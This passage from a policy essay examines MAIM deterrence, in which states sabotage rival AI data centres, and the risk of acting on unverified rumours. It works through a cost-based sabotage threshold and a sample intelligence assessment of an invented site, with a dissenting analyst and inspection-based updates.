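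Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the danger of mistakes, warning that rumours alone could make a state fear that its rival was fortifying its data centres for a dangerous project. They want governments to agree in advance on what each step of the ladder means, and to build large data centres far from cities. They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that no state has to rely only on spying to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service.

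Critics doubt that rivals would know when to act. Peter Wildeford argues in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI progress happens largely out of sight and has no obvious point at which a rival must respond. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs clearer limits, set early enough for a rival to notice a violation and respond.

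Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that AI companies are easy to spy on. They say a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to reach most companies' projects. This may well be true of a famous laboratory with thousands of employees, but it helps much less with the broker's building, because a spy has to know whose phone to attack. Setting earlier limits would also produce more false alarms, because it would mean acting on visible early signs, such as a large new power supply, that lawful data centres share.

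Covert sabotage may be more tempting than a missile strike because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, training runs often go wrong by themselves, which would help to hide an attack, and the diplomatic damage might be small. Suppose a government sets F at 2 and M at 10. Its threshold is 2 ÷ 12, or just under 17%, so it would sabotage the invented site. If it applied the same rule to a hundred such sites, it would damage about 83 innocent ones.

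The government's value for F is probably too low. It leaves out most of the harm to the innocent data centres' owners and customers, who might include hospitals. It also assumes the sabotage stays secret. If the other state discovers the sabotage, it will know that its rival attacked an ordinary business because of a rumour, and it may retaliate against data centres it suspects for equally poor reasons. MAIM could therefore deter some dangerous projects and still be a very bad way to deal with unverified reports.

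The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would also let its members disrupt the development of superintelligence if necessary, but they could demand an inspection first. A government that can get inspectors into a building within weeks loses little by not attacking it today, so M for an attack is low. M rises again if the other state refuses every inspection, which is one reason access matters so much to the safety of any such agreement.

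### A model assessment

An official deciding about the invented site needs the main estimate, the reasons for it and the strongest disagreement. ODNI also requires analysts to consider other explanations and, where appropriate, to name developments that would change their judgement. Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, analysts should distinguish judgements based on information from those based entirely on assumptions.

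The dissent should have its own line here because it could change the decision. One analyst suspects that the rumour grew out of the odd trade record, which would mean the team has counted that record twice. The probability would then be about 4%, below the 5% threshold for an inspection. An official who gives the analyst a one-in-four chance of being right should use a probability of about 14%, which still justifies an inspection.

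> The site has about a 17% chance, or one in six, of being a covert AI facility, which is "very unlikely (5–20%)" on the US scale. The team has low confidence in this estimate because it had to guess how common covert facilities are and how often rumours name innocent sites. A rumour from an untested source names the site, trade records show servers at an implausible price, and the site has an unusual pattern of heat and power use. A recent search found nothing, but it had only a 30% chance of finding a real facility. A lawful data centre could explain both the servers and the heat, and the team has no evidence of what any computers there are doing. One analyst puts the chance at 4% because they believe the rumour grew out of the trade record. Finding restricted servers in a lender's or supplier's files would raise the team's estimate to about 75%, and files without them would lower it to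 about 13%. An inspection that found the chips would raise it to about 95%, and a clean inspection would lower it to about 1%. The team is now tracing the rumour to its origin, which should show whether the dissenting analyst is right.
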